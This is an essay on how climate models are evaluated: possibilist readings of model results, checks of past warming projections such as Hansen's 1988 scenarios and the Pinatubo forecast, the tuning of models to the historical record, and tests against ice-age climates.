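In 2015, Betz defined a serious possibility as a statement consistent with everything scientists know at the time. A model built on false assumptions might produce a result that conflicts with that knowledge in a way nobody has noticed, so scientists cannot infer that 3.6 °C is possible merely because a model gave that figure. Betz also withdrew the choice between his two rules. He thought policymakers should hear which possibilities scientists have verified, which they have refuted and which someone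 has merely put forward. In a conference paper, he suggested that simulations in some disciplines might be more useful for thinking up possibilities than for checking them.

Katzav has a related but less demanding view. He counts a model result as a real possibility if it is compatible with the basic way things are in the climate system and nobody knows that it won't happen. A model with false details can produce such a result.

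Dethier (2023) argues in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models* that neither version can serve as a general account of climate models. Every science uses false assumptions, he says, so their presence is not a good enough reason to read a model's results as mere possibilities. Astronomers treat planets as points with no size and still calculate their speeds correctly. He accepts that climate models are unreliable for some purposes, but thinks scientists should find out which ones.

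His next argument concerns studies that divide past warming among its causes. Scientists compare the observed pattern of temperature change with the pattern each cause would leave, which they usually get from climate models. Greenhouse gases, for instance, warm the surface and cool the upper atmosphere. If model results are mere possibilities, a finding that greenhouse gases caused 95% of the warming is also only a possibility, and scientists would have to discard much of what they consider their most successful work.

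Dethier also argues that listing possibilities is a poor way to learn about extremes. If models were random draws from a normal distribution, scientists would need 14 of them for an even chance that at least one would show an outcome with a 5% probability. Older sets of models clustered more tightly than that, so scientists would have needed more models. A statistician who knows that a set of models underrepresents extremes can widen the distribution to compensate, but someone who only lists possibilities has no distribution to widen. This argument works better against a range drawn from existing models than against Betz's rule, which keeps extreme outcomes in the range even if no model has produced them.

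Dethier allows that possibilities may sometimes be the right thing to give policymakers. He compares this to rounding a number, which is sensible at the end of a calculation but causes errors if done at every step.

### A test that the hot model fails

The verdicts differ more clearly when new evidence arrives. Suppose that over the next 20 years greenhouse warming grows by a quarter and the cooling from particles halves. The cool model then projects 0.4 °C of further warming and the hot model 0.85 °C. In this example, thermometers show 0.42 °C, and internal variability rarely changes a 20-year figure by more than 0.15 °C.

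On Parker's view, this is strong evidence that the hot model is inadequate for the 0.5 °C purpose, because it shows that the model responds too strongly to greenhouse gases, and that error would grow by 2100. It also supports the cool model, as long as there is an argument that the cool model's other formulas will remain accurate in a warmer world.

If an adequate model had a 90% chance of passing and an inadequate one 30%, a Bayesian would raise the probability that the cool model is adequate from 60% to about 82%. A severe tester would accept only the narrower claim that the cool model has the balance between greenhouse warming and particle cooling about right. A model with the hot model's balance would almost certainly have failed, so the test of that claim is severe. The test of the 0.5 °C hypothesis is not, because 30% of inadequate models would pass, including some whose cloud formulas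 go wrong later.

Under Betz's method, scientists can rule out 3.6 °C only by showing that it conflicts with what they know about the climate. The hot model's failure is not enough, because clouds might amplify the warming in a way that neither model includes and still bring the world to 3.6 °C. A government deciding how high to build a sea wall may well want to know that 3.6 °C remains possible, while one comparing the costs of two emissions paths will probably want the Bayesian's 82%, even if it is rough.

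### Retreating to an easier purpose

An obvious weakness of adequacy for purpose is that a determined defender could always find another purpose that the model served, and the charge of unfalsifiability would apply again. If a model's projection of warming is off by 0.8 °C, its defenders can say it was adequate to within 1 °C. If it is off by more, they can say it got the direction right or revealed a possibility.

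Parker even recommends a move that looks like this one. Katzav had argued that her standard was too demanding for climate models, and that scientists should ask only whether results are real possibilities. Parker replied that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose. She advised that if it is unclear whether a model is adequate for one purpose, scientists can consider a related purpose that is easier to achieve.

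The advice is sound if scientists follow it before the result is in. A modeller who decides in advance that the evidence supports a margin of 1 °C but not 0.5 °C is honestly stating what the model can do. But if the modeller claims a margin of 0.5 °C and the model misses by 0.8 °C, that claim is refuted. A claim of 1 °C may well be true, but it is a different hypothesis. A result within the wider margin also provides less support, as with any wide range. The objection therefore holds only against scientists who don't specify the purpose and the tolerance beforehand.

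Some engineers already do this. According to Parker, they set performance requirements for each component of a model in advance, based on what the whole model is for. For example, a certain variable might have to stay within 5% of its observed value. The tolerance can also come from the decision at stake. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues built a model for comparing long-term water policies in the Rhine delta, and checked whether it correctly placed water levels in important lakes above or below the point where serious damage begins. They also checked several other things and judged the model fit for its purpose, but Parker notes that they did not explain why passing those checks was enough.

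The generation of climate models that appeared around 2020 presented scientists with a harder case, because a substantial fraction of them projected implausibly large warming. Parker's 2022 talk *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* described how scientists examined the models further, then gave some less weight or excluded them when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the models with the largest warming did relatively poorly on tests of whether they were fit for projecting warming.

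The episode shows that a model can fail for one purpose and remain in use for another, as Parker's view allows. But scientists looked more closely because the projections disagreed with decades of earlier estimates, and they chose at least some of the tests after seeing the results. A sceptic would want to know whether scientists would have examined the new models as hard if the projected warming had been implausibly low. Scientists could have answered that by publishing their requirements before running the models.

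For the 0.5 °C hypothesis, such requirements would specify the model version, the forcing path and the starting period for measuring the warming. They would use a 20-year average around 2100, so that one El Niño could not decide the result, and require the modellers to rerun the model with the measured forcings. They could also include a condition that can be checked before 2100, for instance that the model's 20-year trends stay within 0.15 °C of the observed ones, and state how many misses would lead the modellers to stop using the model for this purpose.

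## Forecasts whose dates have passed

Scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970, and the older ones can now be checked against recorded temperatures. These old projections are the most direct reply to the charge of unfalsifiability, because nobody could have tuned them to measurements that did not exist yet. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 of them and found that 10 were consistent with the warming that followed. After allowing for errors in the assumed forcing, it found that 14 were consistent.

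One of the four authors was Gavin Schmidt, whose NASA institute had produced several of the projections. The authors put their code and data online, so a suspicious reader can repeat the work.

### Warming over time and warming per unit of forcing

The authors looked for papers from before the early 1990s that gave future temperatures for at least two dates and stated how much carbon dioxide they assumed. Eleven papers qualified, containing 14 projections. The IPCC's reports of 1990, 1996 and 2001 supplied three more projections. The authors analysed the IPCC's 2007 projection separately, because ten years of data was too little to say much about it.

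The study compared each projection with five temperature records, from the year it was published to 2017, or to the year it ended if that was earlier. A projection passed if the 95% margin of error for the difference between its trend and the observed trend included zero. Of the seven that failed, four had too much warming and three too little.

To allow for wrongly assumed emissions, the second measure divides warming by forcing:

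implied response = *F* × Δ*T* / Δ*F*

Here Δ*T* is the change in temperature, Δ*F* is the change in human-caused forcing over the same period, and *F* is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. The result is an estimate of the planet's warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. It is lower than climate sensitivity because the deep ocean would still be warming.

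In an invented example, a forecaster expects 0.3 °C of warming a decade from forcing that grows by 0.6 watts per square metre a decade. The forcing actually grows by only 0.4, and the world warms by 0.2 °C a decade, so the forecast is 50% too warm. But doubling CO2 adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, and the implied warming from that is 3.7 × 0.3/0.6 = 1.85 °C in the forecast and 3.7 × 0.2/0.4 = 1.85 °C in the observations. The model's physics therefore passes this test.

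Five of the real projections that failed on temperature passed on implied response. One, J. Murray Mitchell's from 1970, passed on temperature but failed on implied response. It had matched the observed warming only because it combined too little forcing with too strong a response.

Two projections failed both tests. One of them, a model Rasool and Schneider published in 1971, got the physics badly wrong and projected far too little warming. According to Schmidt's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), the main reason was that their formulas left out an adjustment in the upper atmosphere and some of the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider himself pointed out the problem in 1975, and he and Thompson published a new calculation in 1981. It projected too much warming but passed the implied-response test. The corrected calculation could therefore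 be checked against decades of new data, as critics of repaired models ask.

### Hansen's three scenarios

The best-known failed temperature projection is the one NASA climate scientist James Hansen published in 1988, the year he testified to the US Congress about global warming. His team ran one model on three forcing paths. Scenario A assumed fast-growing emissions, Scenario C assumed drastic cuts, and the team called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible".

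The table gives the skill scores that Hausfather and colleagues calculated for 1988–2017. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the forecast did no better than one of no change. The last column comes from RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026.

| Scenario | Growth of forcing against the best estimate | Skill on temperature | Skill on implied response | Trend since 1984, °C a decade (observed: 0.23) |
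|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% faster | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| B | 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| C | roughly flat after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Scenario B projected about 54% too much warming between 1988 and 2017. Much of the excess arose because methane and the chlorine compounds once used in refrigerators and spray cans increased more slowly than Hansen's team had assumed. The scenario's forcing was about 27% too high, so the model also warmed roughly 21% too much for each unit of forcing (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21). That 21% is within the margin of error, so Scenario B passes the second test.

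Pielke commented under Schmidt's article that the paper had confirmed that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot", which he said had long been obvious. He was right about Scenarios A and B. He had also written in 2008 that nobody should fault Hansen for failing to foresee energy use or policy, but that doesn't excuse the remaining 21%. RealClimate noted in 2009 that Hansen's old model had a climate sensitivity of 4.2 °C, compared with a best estimate of about 3 °C.

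### The first IPCC report

David Frame and Dáithí Stone similarly checked the IPCC's 1990 report in a 2013 paper. According to The Conversation's *20 years on climate change projections have come true*, the report's best estimate was 1.1 °C of warming between 1990 and 2030, or about 0.55 °C by the halfway point in 2010. Fox News (2012) reported observed warming of 0.35 °C in one temperature record and 0.39 °C in another.

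Frame and Stone used 587 stretches of 21 years from model runs with constant forcing to see how much of the shortfall could be chance. The blogger dana1981 (2012), in *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers Validating IPCC Warming Projections*, reports that in 90% of them, internal variability changed temperature by no more than 0.19 °C in either direction. A shortfall of 0.16 °C is inside that range, and one of 0.20 °C is just outside. A forecast of no warming would have missed by about twice as much.

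Frame and Stone also reran a simple model, similar to the one behind the 1990 estimate, using actual greenhouse gas emissions. These had grown about 20% more slowly than in the IPCC's business-as-usual scenario, partly because of the collapse of the Soviet Union and the treaty that protects the ozone layer. They concluded that the evidence strongly supported the expected response to greenhouse gases, but conceded that nobody could be certain the estimate was accurate "for the right reasons".

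The full forecast covers the 40 years to 2030. If the world warmed throughout that period at 0.23 °C a decade, the rate observed since 1984, the total would be about 0.9 °C, somewhat less than the IPCC's 1.1 °C.

### Whether the correction rescues failed forecasts

The second measure would be seriously flawed if modellers could excuse a failed forecast by choosing a new forcing to make the temperatures fit. Hausfather and colleagues instead used a published set of forcing estimates and applied the same formula to all 17 projections. Mitchell's projection, which had passed on the first measure, failed on the second.

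The objection still has some merit. Scientists know the real forcing only roughly, and the second measure includes that uncertainty as well as the uncertainty in temperature. The wider margin makes it easier for a projection to pass. More projections passed after the correction, but the average skill score was 0.69 on both measures, so they were no closer to the observations on average.

The size of the correction also depends on who makes it. In 2009, RealClimate put the excess forcing in Scenario B at about 10%, far below the 27% that Hausfather and colleagues later found for a longer period. For the 1990 IPCC report, 20% slower growth in greenhouse gases than assumed means the assumed growth was 25% too fast, but Hausfather and colleagues put the excess at 55% for all human-caused forcing. A modeller who could choose between such figures after seeing the temperatures would have considerable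 freedom to make the forecast fit.

Scenario C shows another limit. It came from the same model as Scenario B, so the two should have nearly the same implied response, yet C failed and B passed. The formula assumes that warming responds to forcing without delay. In Scenario C, forcing levelled off after 2000 while the ocean was still warming in response to the earlier increase, so dividing warming by forcing gives too high a figure. Hausfather and colleagues nevertheless counted the scenario as a failure.

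If a critic rejects the correction altogether, ten forecasts pass and seven fail. That is a worse record for the modellers, but forecasts that failed can hardly have been unfalsifiable.

### Whether a simple trend line would have done as well

Global temperature has risen fairly steadily since the 1970s, so forecasting more of the same may not take a climate model. The skill scores compare each projection only with a forecast of no change. Put simply:

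skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of the simpler forecast)

As an invented example, suppose the world warms by 0.20 °C a decade, a model projected 0.25 °C, and extending the previous trend in a straight line gave 0.17 °C. Measured against a forecast of no change, the model's skill is 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75, which looks good. Measured against the extended trend, it is 1 − 0.05/0.03, or about −0.67, because the trend forecast was more accurate than the model.

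In the early 1970s, scientists thought that the world had been cooling for a few decades, so extending the recent trend would have produced a poor forecast of slight cooling. In the projections of that decade, temperature rose because carbon dioxide was rising, and all except Rasool and Schneider's scored between 0.67 and 0.91 on temperature.

The later projections were easier to get right, since the warming was already under way. The IPCC's 2001 projection scored 0.81, which means its trend was off by about a fifth. A straight-line extension of the earlier warming would have scored as well if it came within a fifth of the observed trend. Hausfather and colleagues did not compare the models with such a line, so their scores don't show that the models of the 1990s and 2000s were more accurate than one.

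A trend line, however, does not include forcing, so a government cannot use it to estimate how much less the world would warm if emissions fell. Even if a climate model and a trend line forecast equally well, the model is more useful for choosing a policy, provided that its response to forcing is right.

In a comment under Schmidt's article, the climate scientist George Tselioudis wrote that greenhouse gases have dominated natural variability so thoroughly that even the models of the 1970s, with no real ocean circulation and only rudimentary clouds, captured the trend. Their success supports the basic physics, but it also means that a modern model's match with the same trend is little evidence that its ocean currents and cloud formulas are right.

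### A forecast of cooling

Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991 and put sulphuric acid droplets into the upper atmosphere. Neither a trend line nor a forecast of no change would have anticipated the effect on the climate. Hansen's team estimated the forcing from data presented at a meeting in Washington on 11 September 1991, and ran the same model that had produced the 1988 scenarios.

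Hansen, Lacis and colleagues published the forecast in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (1992), before most of its dates had arrived. They expected cooling to begin late in 1991, peak at about half a degree late in 1992 and outweigh the warming from a developing El Niño. They expected record warmth to return in the later 1990s.

Hansen called the Pinatubo eruption "an acid test" of his ability to simulate climate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*. The same article quotes an American Geophysical Union report that recent major eruptions had cooled the globe by 0.2 to 0.3 °C. Pinatubo was larger than most of them, but a forecaster relying only on that history would probably have expected less cooling than Hansen did.

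Global surface temperature fell by up to half a degree in 1992. *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news article in *Science*, reported from the year-end figures that the cooling matched the forecast. Zimmer (1994) wrote that the coolest point came late in 1992 and was followed by a gradual recovery. The model had also correctly forecast unusually cool summers in continental interiors. *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, a separate study by Parker, Wilson and colleagues that compared measurements with a model, put the greatest cooling in mid-1992 and judged it roughly as predicted.

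*A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (1996), by Hansen, Sato and colleagues, also reported what the forecast got wrong. The model cooled somewhat too much overall. The northern winters of 1992 and 1993 were about 0.4 °C warmer than in the model, with the extra warmth over Asia and North America. The upper atmosphere stayed warm longer than in the model because the droplets grew, whereas the team had assumed they would shrink as they had after an earlier eruption.

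By Deborah Mayo's standard, Pinatubo was a severe test of the claim that the model roughly captured the planet's response to a sudden loss of sunlight, because a model that got that response badly wrong would probably have missed the size or timing of the cooling. It was a much weaker test of long-term warming. Hansen, Sato and colleagues wrote that the short-term response to a volcano depends only weakly on climate sensitivity, so a model with a sensitivity well below Hansen's 4.2 °C might have passed too.

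### Checks from 2026

RealClimate's January 2026 update also covers newer models, which modelling centres release in generations. It describes the long-term trends in the generation from about 2011 as a good fit to the observations. But the trend period starts in 1979, and the models used known forcings up to 2005, so more than half of that period is a hindcast.

The generation of models from about 2021 includes the implausibly hot ones, and only its results for the years since 2015 are projections. RealClimate shows the results for all the models and for just those whose response falls in the IPCC's likely range. The screened models closely match sea surface temperatures, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because observations helped set the range used to select them.

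Critics keep their own tallies, such as Spencer's (2026) *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025*, which ranks models and observations by their rate of warming. Two of the four observational datasets he averages show warming of 0.205 °C a decade. The observations have moved up one place since his previous ranking, mainly because 2024 was unusually warm. Spencer and the modellers broadly agree about how much the world has warmed, so their dispute is about what the models projected.

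The proposal closest to what Pielke had asked for is *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of standard tests for climate models. It uses the warming since 1950 as a "falsification test". Each model's scorecard will open with the result, with a flag if the model is inconsistent with the observed warming. This mostly tests simulations of the past, so a modeller could tune a model to pass. *ClimateBench v2.0* also tests whether a model cools the Northern Hemisphere relative to the Southern after the Pinatubo eruption and moves tropical rainfall in the right direction.

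### Rainfall, regions and larger warming

A correct global average can hide large regional errors, because too much predicted warming in one place offsets too little in another. RealClimate reported that the average of the models from about 2004 was almost indistinguishable from the observed global trend, yet the same models "grossly underestimated" changes in the Arctic. Anyone who trusted their sea ice forecasts because they were right about global temperature would have been badly misled. The IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods* (2021) charts the temperature ranges that its first report, in 1990, gave for several regions up to 2030.

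Most projections from before 1988 came from simple models that balanced heat and did not simulate storms or winds, so they cannot support any claim about rainfall. Newer models calculate rainfall, with known faults. A 2019 review in *Nature Climate Change*, quoted by a reader under Schmidt's article, lists a spurious second band of heavy rain in the tropical Pacific and an Amazon that is too dry. A model can have both faults and still project the right amount of warming. Schmidt warned in 2005 that climate models are no use for local conditions such as the wind in Manhattan, and that one should expect better results only for areas the size of western Europe or larger.

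The old projections also cover only about 1 °C of warming. Over that range, warming has risen roughly in proportion to forcing, as the implied-response formula assumes, but that relationship may not hold at 3 °C. The climate scientist Reto Knutti, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, wants models to "do the right thing for the right reason", because people use them beyond the range in which they have been evaluated. Even within that range, the forecasts do not narrowly constrain sensitivity. Hansen's model passed on implied response with a sensitivity of 4.2 °C, and a model with a sensitivity of 3 °C could have passed as well. A doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually, over centuries, warm the planet by 1.2 °C more in the first model than in the second.

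## Simulations of the past and the problem of tuning

Climate forecasts take decades to check, and by then modellers have usually replaced the models that made them. Modellers can test a new model as soon as it runs by making a hindcast, a simulation of a past period that they compare with observations. But they know the observations in advance and could adjust many settings until the simulation matches them.

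### Making and scoring a hindcast

To simulate the period since 1850, modellers start from a settled state, as they do for a projection. Reaching that state can take thousands of simulated years. They then enter estimates of how greenhouse gases, airborne particles, volcanic activity and the sun's output changed each year. This run is a standard experiment in the project that modelling centres use to compare their models. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 35 groups had submitted 89 versions of their models to the project's latest round by 2020.

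Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, tested a model from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. They ran it 100 times from different starting states and measured the warming from 1850–1899 to 1976–2005. The average of the runs matched the observed warming, as it should, because averaging removes most internal variability. The observed temperature also stayed within the spread of the runs nearly all the time, as it should, since the real world is in effect one more run.

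Demanding an exact match between simulated and observed warming makes no sense. Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, estimate that internal variability alone can shift a century's warming by about 0.1 °C either way, so a modeller who insists on a closer match is partly fitting the model to chance. The choice of temperature record matters about as much. Mauritsen and Roeckner used one that estimates temperatures in regions without thermometers, which adds about 0.1 °C to the observed warming.

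According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the IPCC had very high confidence in 2021 that current models reproduce past global temperatures well enough to help determine how much of the warming people caused. A good match gives less reason for confidence in the models if modellers tuned the models to produce it.

### Which settings modellers adjust

Cloud formulas contain numbers that nobody can measure at the scale of a grid cell, such as the average speed at which ice crystals fall, or the rate at which rising cloudy air mixes with the drier air around it. Modellers begin with a plausible range for each number, which they take from theory, observations or detailed simulations of a few clouds. Tuning means choosing a value. Hourdin and colleagues describe three stages:

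1. Modellers adjust a single formula, often in a model of one column of air.
2. They adjust a whole component, for example an atmosphere above a sea surface that they hold at its measured temperatures.
3. They join the components and adjust the full model.

Modellers mainly tune the planet's energy balance. The Earth receives about 340 watts per square metre from the sun and returns nearly all of it to space, as reflected sunlight and as heat. An error of 1 watt in this balance typically changes a model's surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts overall, but scientists know that figure only to within several watts, so modellers usually correct the balance by adjusting clouds. If they make ice crystals fall faster, for instance, less ice cloud remains, and the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat. They look for a fall speed at which the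 absorbed sunlight and the heat lost are both close to the measured 240 watts.

This gets a model's average temperature about right. It doesn't directly set how much the model warms when carbon dioxide rises, which a hindcast of the twentieth century should test. Modellers disagree about whether they may tune the warming as well. In a 2014 survey that Hourdin and colleagues report, 22 of 23 modelling centres said they adjusted settings to obtain desired properties such as energy balance. But 35% rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing their model, while 30% did not consider it at all.

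A modeller who doesn't tune to the warming record may still use it indirectly. A referee for *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers* (2017) asked whether "no tuning" to the historical record meant none at all, and was told that it did. Yet the same exchange mentions that the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) limited the cooling from airborne particles to 1.5 watts per square metre, following IPCC guidance. Such a limit also excludes some versions of the model that would have warmed too little to match the record.

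For a long time modellers published little about tuning. The comparison project for the models of about 2011 did not require centres to describe it. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers regarded tuning as "an unavoidable but dirty part of climate modeling", closer to engineering than to science, and may have worried that discussing it would help people who dispute climate projections. Hourdin and colleagues asked every centre to publish its tuning targets, to state whether it had used the warming record, and to report any setting it had pushed to its limit.

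*Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012), by Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues, was an early exception. The Hamburg team compared three plausible ways of tuning its model and found that the choice affected climate sensitivity less than they had expected. RealClimate has urged other groups to publish alternative tunings, so that the spread of projections includes this source of uncertainty. The blog also distinguishes choosing a parameter value within reasonable bounds from adding artificial flows of heat or water to correct a model's errors, a practice that was once more common.

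Climate models are hard to fit to observations, even though John von Neumann's joke about the elephant implies that a few free settings can fit anything. Many models make the sea surface too warm in the eastern tropical oceans, and tuning often fails to remove the error. Improving one feature also tends to worsen another. For example, Hourdin and colleagues note that making the variations in tropical rainfall within a season more realistic often makes the average climate less realistic.

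### Errors that cancel

Even so, errors can cancel, as they did in the invented hot model. In *The art and science of climate model tuning*, Curry (2016) asked how climate models could all reproduce twentieth-century warming accurately when their sensitivities differed by a factor of two.

Nine years earlier, *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) had provided a large part of the answer. Total human forcing also differed by a factor of two between models and tended to be smaller in those with higher sensitivity. Most of the difference came from airborne particles, whose forcing varied threefold.

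A formula that Hourdin and colleagues use shows why this works. With the signs arranged so that every term is positive, it reads:

warming so far ≈ *F* / (*κ* + *λ*)

Here *F* is the total forcing, *κ* is the heat the deep ocean absorbs per degree of warming, and *λ* is the extra heat the planet loses to space per degree. A small *λ* means a high sensitivity, because the planet has to warm a lot before it loses enough heat to restore the balance. In the models, *κ* and *λ* add up to about 2 on average, and the forcing in 2003 was about 1.7 watts per square metre, so the warming comes to about 0.85 °C.

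In an invented example, two models both have a *κ* of 0.7 and a greenhouse forcing of 2.6 watts per square metre. One has a *λ* of 0.8, which gives a sensitivity of 3.7/0.8, or about 4.6 °C. The other has a *λ* of 1.6 and a sensitivity of 2.3 °C. To warm by 0.85 °C, the more sensitive model needs a total forcing of about 1.3 watts per square metre, and the other needs about 2.0. Particles must therefore offset about 1.3 watts of the greenhouse forcing in the first model and about 0.6 in the second. Both values fit within a threefold range, and the two hindcasts end at the same temperature.

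Kiehl's finding doesn't prove that anyone matched the numbers on purpose. A modeller might stop changing a setting once the simulated past looks right, or leave out a process because the model seems to do well without it. Mauritsen and Roeckner acknowledge that the Hamburg team long saw no need to include the effect of particles on clouds in their model, because its simulation of past warming looked reasonable. Hourdin and colleagues report that the pattern was less clear in the models of about 2011.

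Curry's "every" was also too strong. The Hamburg model of that generation warmed more than the real world had, and a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton warmed less, because particles affected its clouds so strongly. Researchers later found that they could make the Princeton model's warming more realistic by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size than observations support. Anyone who scored only the global temperature would have preferred the altered model and missed the error that made its warming more realistic.

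Errors that cancel out do not necessarily make models exaggerate future warming. Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, examined the same trade-off and concluded that the models, on average, probably underestimated the strength of climate feedbacks over the twentieth century. Feedbacks are responses, such as changes in cloud or ice, that amplify or reduce the initial warming.

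### A model tuned to the warming record on purpose

In October 2013 the Hamburg team finished correcting several programming errors in its atmosphere model. It soon discovered that the corrected model had a climate sensitivity of about 7 °C, twice that of its predecessor. Low clouds over the tropical oceans disappeared quickly as the model warmed, which let in more sunlight. Nothing in the 2012 comparison of three tunings had suggested that the sensitivity could change so much.

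The older model already warmed too much, so the new one was bound to fail a hindcast. The team did not want to restore the programming errors, and at the time it could not adjust the cooling from particles to offset the extra warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner report that it decided instead to lower the model's sensitivity, with a target of 3 °C. The team discussed rejecting anything above 4 °C, and Mauritsen and Roeckner think it would not have accepted a value below 2 °C.

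Measuring the sensitivity of a full model takes weeks or months, so the team used a shortcut that ran overnight. They simulated the atmosphere alone for ten years, and again with the sea surface 4 °C warmer everywhere. The difference in heat loss gave them *λ*, and they estimated:

new sensitivity ≈ old sensitivity × (old *λ* / new *λ*)

The corrected model's *λ* was half the old one, which is how they had arrived at 3.5 × 2 = 7 °C.

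Next they looked for settings that would raise *λ*. The most effective was the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air. Increasing it tenfold made clouds form through a deeper layer instead of almost entirely near the surface, and fewer of them vanished in a warmer climate. Further changes to other parts of the model then raised the sensitivity back to 4.8 °C. The settings that would lower it again left the sea ice too thin and tropical land too dry. The team eventually found a compromise at about 2.8 °C, which produced the successful 100-run hindcast.

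Mauritsen and Roeckner plainly admit that modellers can tune a model to match past warming, as critics charge. The match is therefore weak evidence that the model is right. The model's sensitivity of 2.8 °C is also not independent evidence that the Earth's is near 3 °C, because the team aimed for that figure from the start. Mauritsen and Roeckner say that the target came from the team's collective experience, not from elaborate calculation.

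Mauritsen and Roeckner also suspect that other centres may have quietly discarded models with very high sensitivities, because the two previous generations included fewer of them than one would expect if sensitivity varied at random from one round of development to the next. But they have only their own case as evidence, and they point out that the shortage may simply reflect the small number of models.

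Their last experiment is more encouraging for hindcasts. They tested whether they could have kept the 7 °C sensitivity and offset the extra warming with stronger particle cooling. In a much simpler model that imitates the full one, a sensitivity of 7 °C produced about 0.5 °C too much warming. Increasing the particle cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre corrected the total warming but made the period from the 1960s to the early 2000s too cold. Particle cooling had grown until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse warming kept growing, so the two could not cancel at every date.

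A hindcast that includes the timing of the warming is therefore a harder test than one that includes only the total, but it still isn't decisive. Mauritsen and Roeckner point out that a very sensitive model could also match the curve if its oceans warmed in a pattern that temporarily held back the global temperature. Measurements of how much heat the planet is gaining did not distinguish the two versions either, because the versions differed by only 0.04 watts per square metre and the measurement is uncertain by 0.10.

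### Whether the same data can tune a model and support it

Many climate scientists hold that data used to tune a model cannot also count as evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites IPCC reports from 2007 and 2013 for this view. The philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl disagreed in 2013, arguing that the same data can sometimes both calibrate a model and confirm it.

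In an invented example, a scientist compares two families of climate models and considers them equally likely before looking at the data. Family A has one free setting, which can take ten equally likely values. One value gives the observed temperatures a probability of 0.8, and each of the other nine gives them 0.04. Family B has no free setting and gives them a probability of 0.2.

| Model | Chance before | Probability of the data | Chance after |
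|---|---|---|---|
| A with its best setting | 5% | 0.8 | 25% |
| A with one of the other nine | 45% | 0.04 | 11% |
| B | 50% | 0.2 | 63% |

The best version of A fits the data four times as well as B does. But averaged over its ten versions, family A gives the data a probability of only (0.8 + 9 × 0.04)/10 = 0.116, compared with B's 0.2, so the data favour B. The data also help to tune A by showing which of its settings to use. The chance that the best version of A is right rises from 5% to 25%, even though the chance that any version of A is right falls from 50% to about 37%.

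The scientist has used the data twice without cheating, because she counted the nine settings that fitted badly. A modeller who reports only the 0.8 leaves them out. Tuning doesn't always take away a model's support. If each of the nine other settings had given the data a probability of 0.2, family A would have averaged 0.26 and beaten B, although the modeller would still have had to tune it. Whether tuning takes away support depends on how well the model would have done with the settings that the modeller rejected.

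For a real climate model, that is hard to find out. Each full run takes a lot of computing time, and nobody keeps a complete list of the formulas that modellers tried and dropped. Hourdin and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which statisticians use a few runs to train a fast substitute for the model, which then estimates the results for many other settings. In a method called history matching, modellers use these estimates to rule out unacceptable settings instead of searching for the single best one. This makes them less likely to fit the model to noise and lets them compare projections from the range of versions that remain.

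Mathias Frisch, another philosopher, argued in 2015 that a model's fit to past values of a variable is weaker evidence about the variable's future values if modellers tuned the model to get that fit. This is because success without tuning makes it more likely that the model represents the important processes correctly. An untuned match would have no such advantage if scientists already had good grounds for thinking that the model represented those processes correctly.

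A climate model with a given setting makes the same projections whether its author chose that setting before or after seeing the temperature record, but how the author chose it affects how surprising a match with the record is. A modeller who would have kept adjusting the settings until the temperatures fitted could have got the same match from a model with badly wrong clouds. Such a model would more probably have failed if the modeller had fixed the settings first. Fixing them first also makes the comparison a more severe test by Deborah Mayo's standard.

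Steele and Werndl's position is compatible with most of this. On both views, a tuned match can be some evidence for a model, but the Hamburg model's match to total warming deserves little weight. The shape of its temperature curve deserves somewhat more, because the team tuned the model towards a climate sensitivity and not towards the curve itself.

### Ice ages and warm periods

A better test would use a climate that modellers have not tuned to. In the 2014 survey, centres said they tuned full models mostly with simulations of 1850, the twentieth century or the present, so the distant past is largely independent of tuning. Its climate changes were also much larger. About 20,000 years ago, at the height of the last ice age, ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe, and the air held about a third less carbon dioxide than in 1850. Pollution from burning fuel did not affect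 that climate, so modellers cannot use it to offset a sensitivity that is too high.

Hourdin and colleagues propose using this deliberately. Modellers would build versions with very high and very low sensitivities, tune each to match the twentieth century, and then run them for the ice age or the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago. A version that matched the recent record because its errors cancelled out might well simulate those periods inaccurately.

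CESM2, an NCAR model with a sensitivity above 5 °C, simulated the recent climate well. But when Jiang Zhu and colleagues used it to simulate the last ice age in a 2021 study, the planet became more than 11 °C colder than before industrialisation, while evidence from the period suggests roughly 5 to 7 °C. They traced the excess cooling to the model's clouds and concluded that its projections of future warming were probably too high.

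In 2022 the same group removed an unjustified limit on the number of ice particles in clouds and shortened the time steps of the cloud calculation. The simulated ice age was then much closer to the evidence, and the model's sensitivity fell to about 4 °C. The repair has a physical justification, but the ice age is no longer new evidence for the repaired model. Testing it again would require another period or another kind of measurement.

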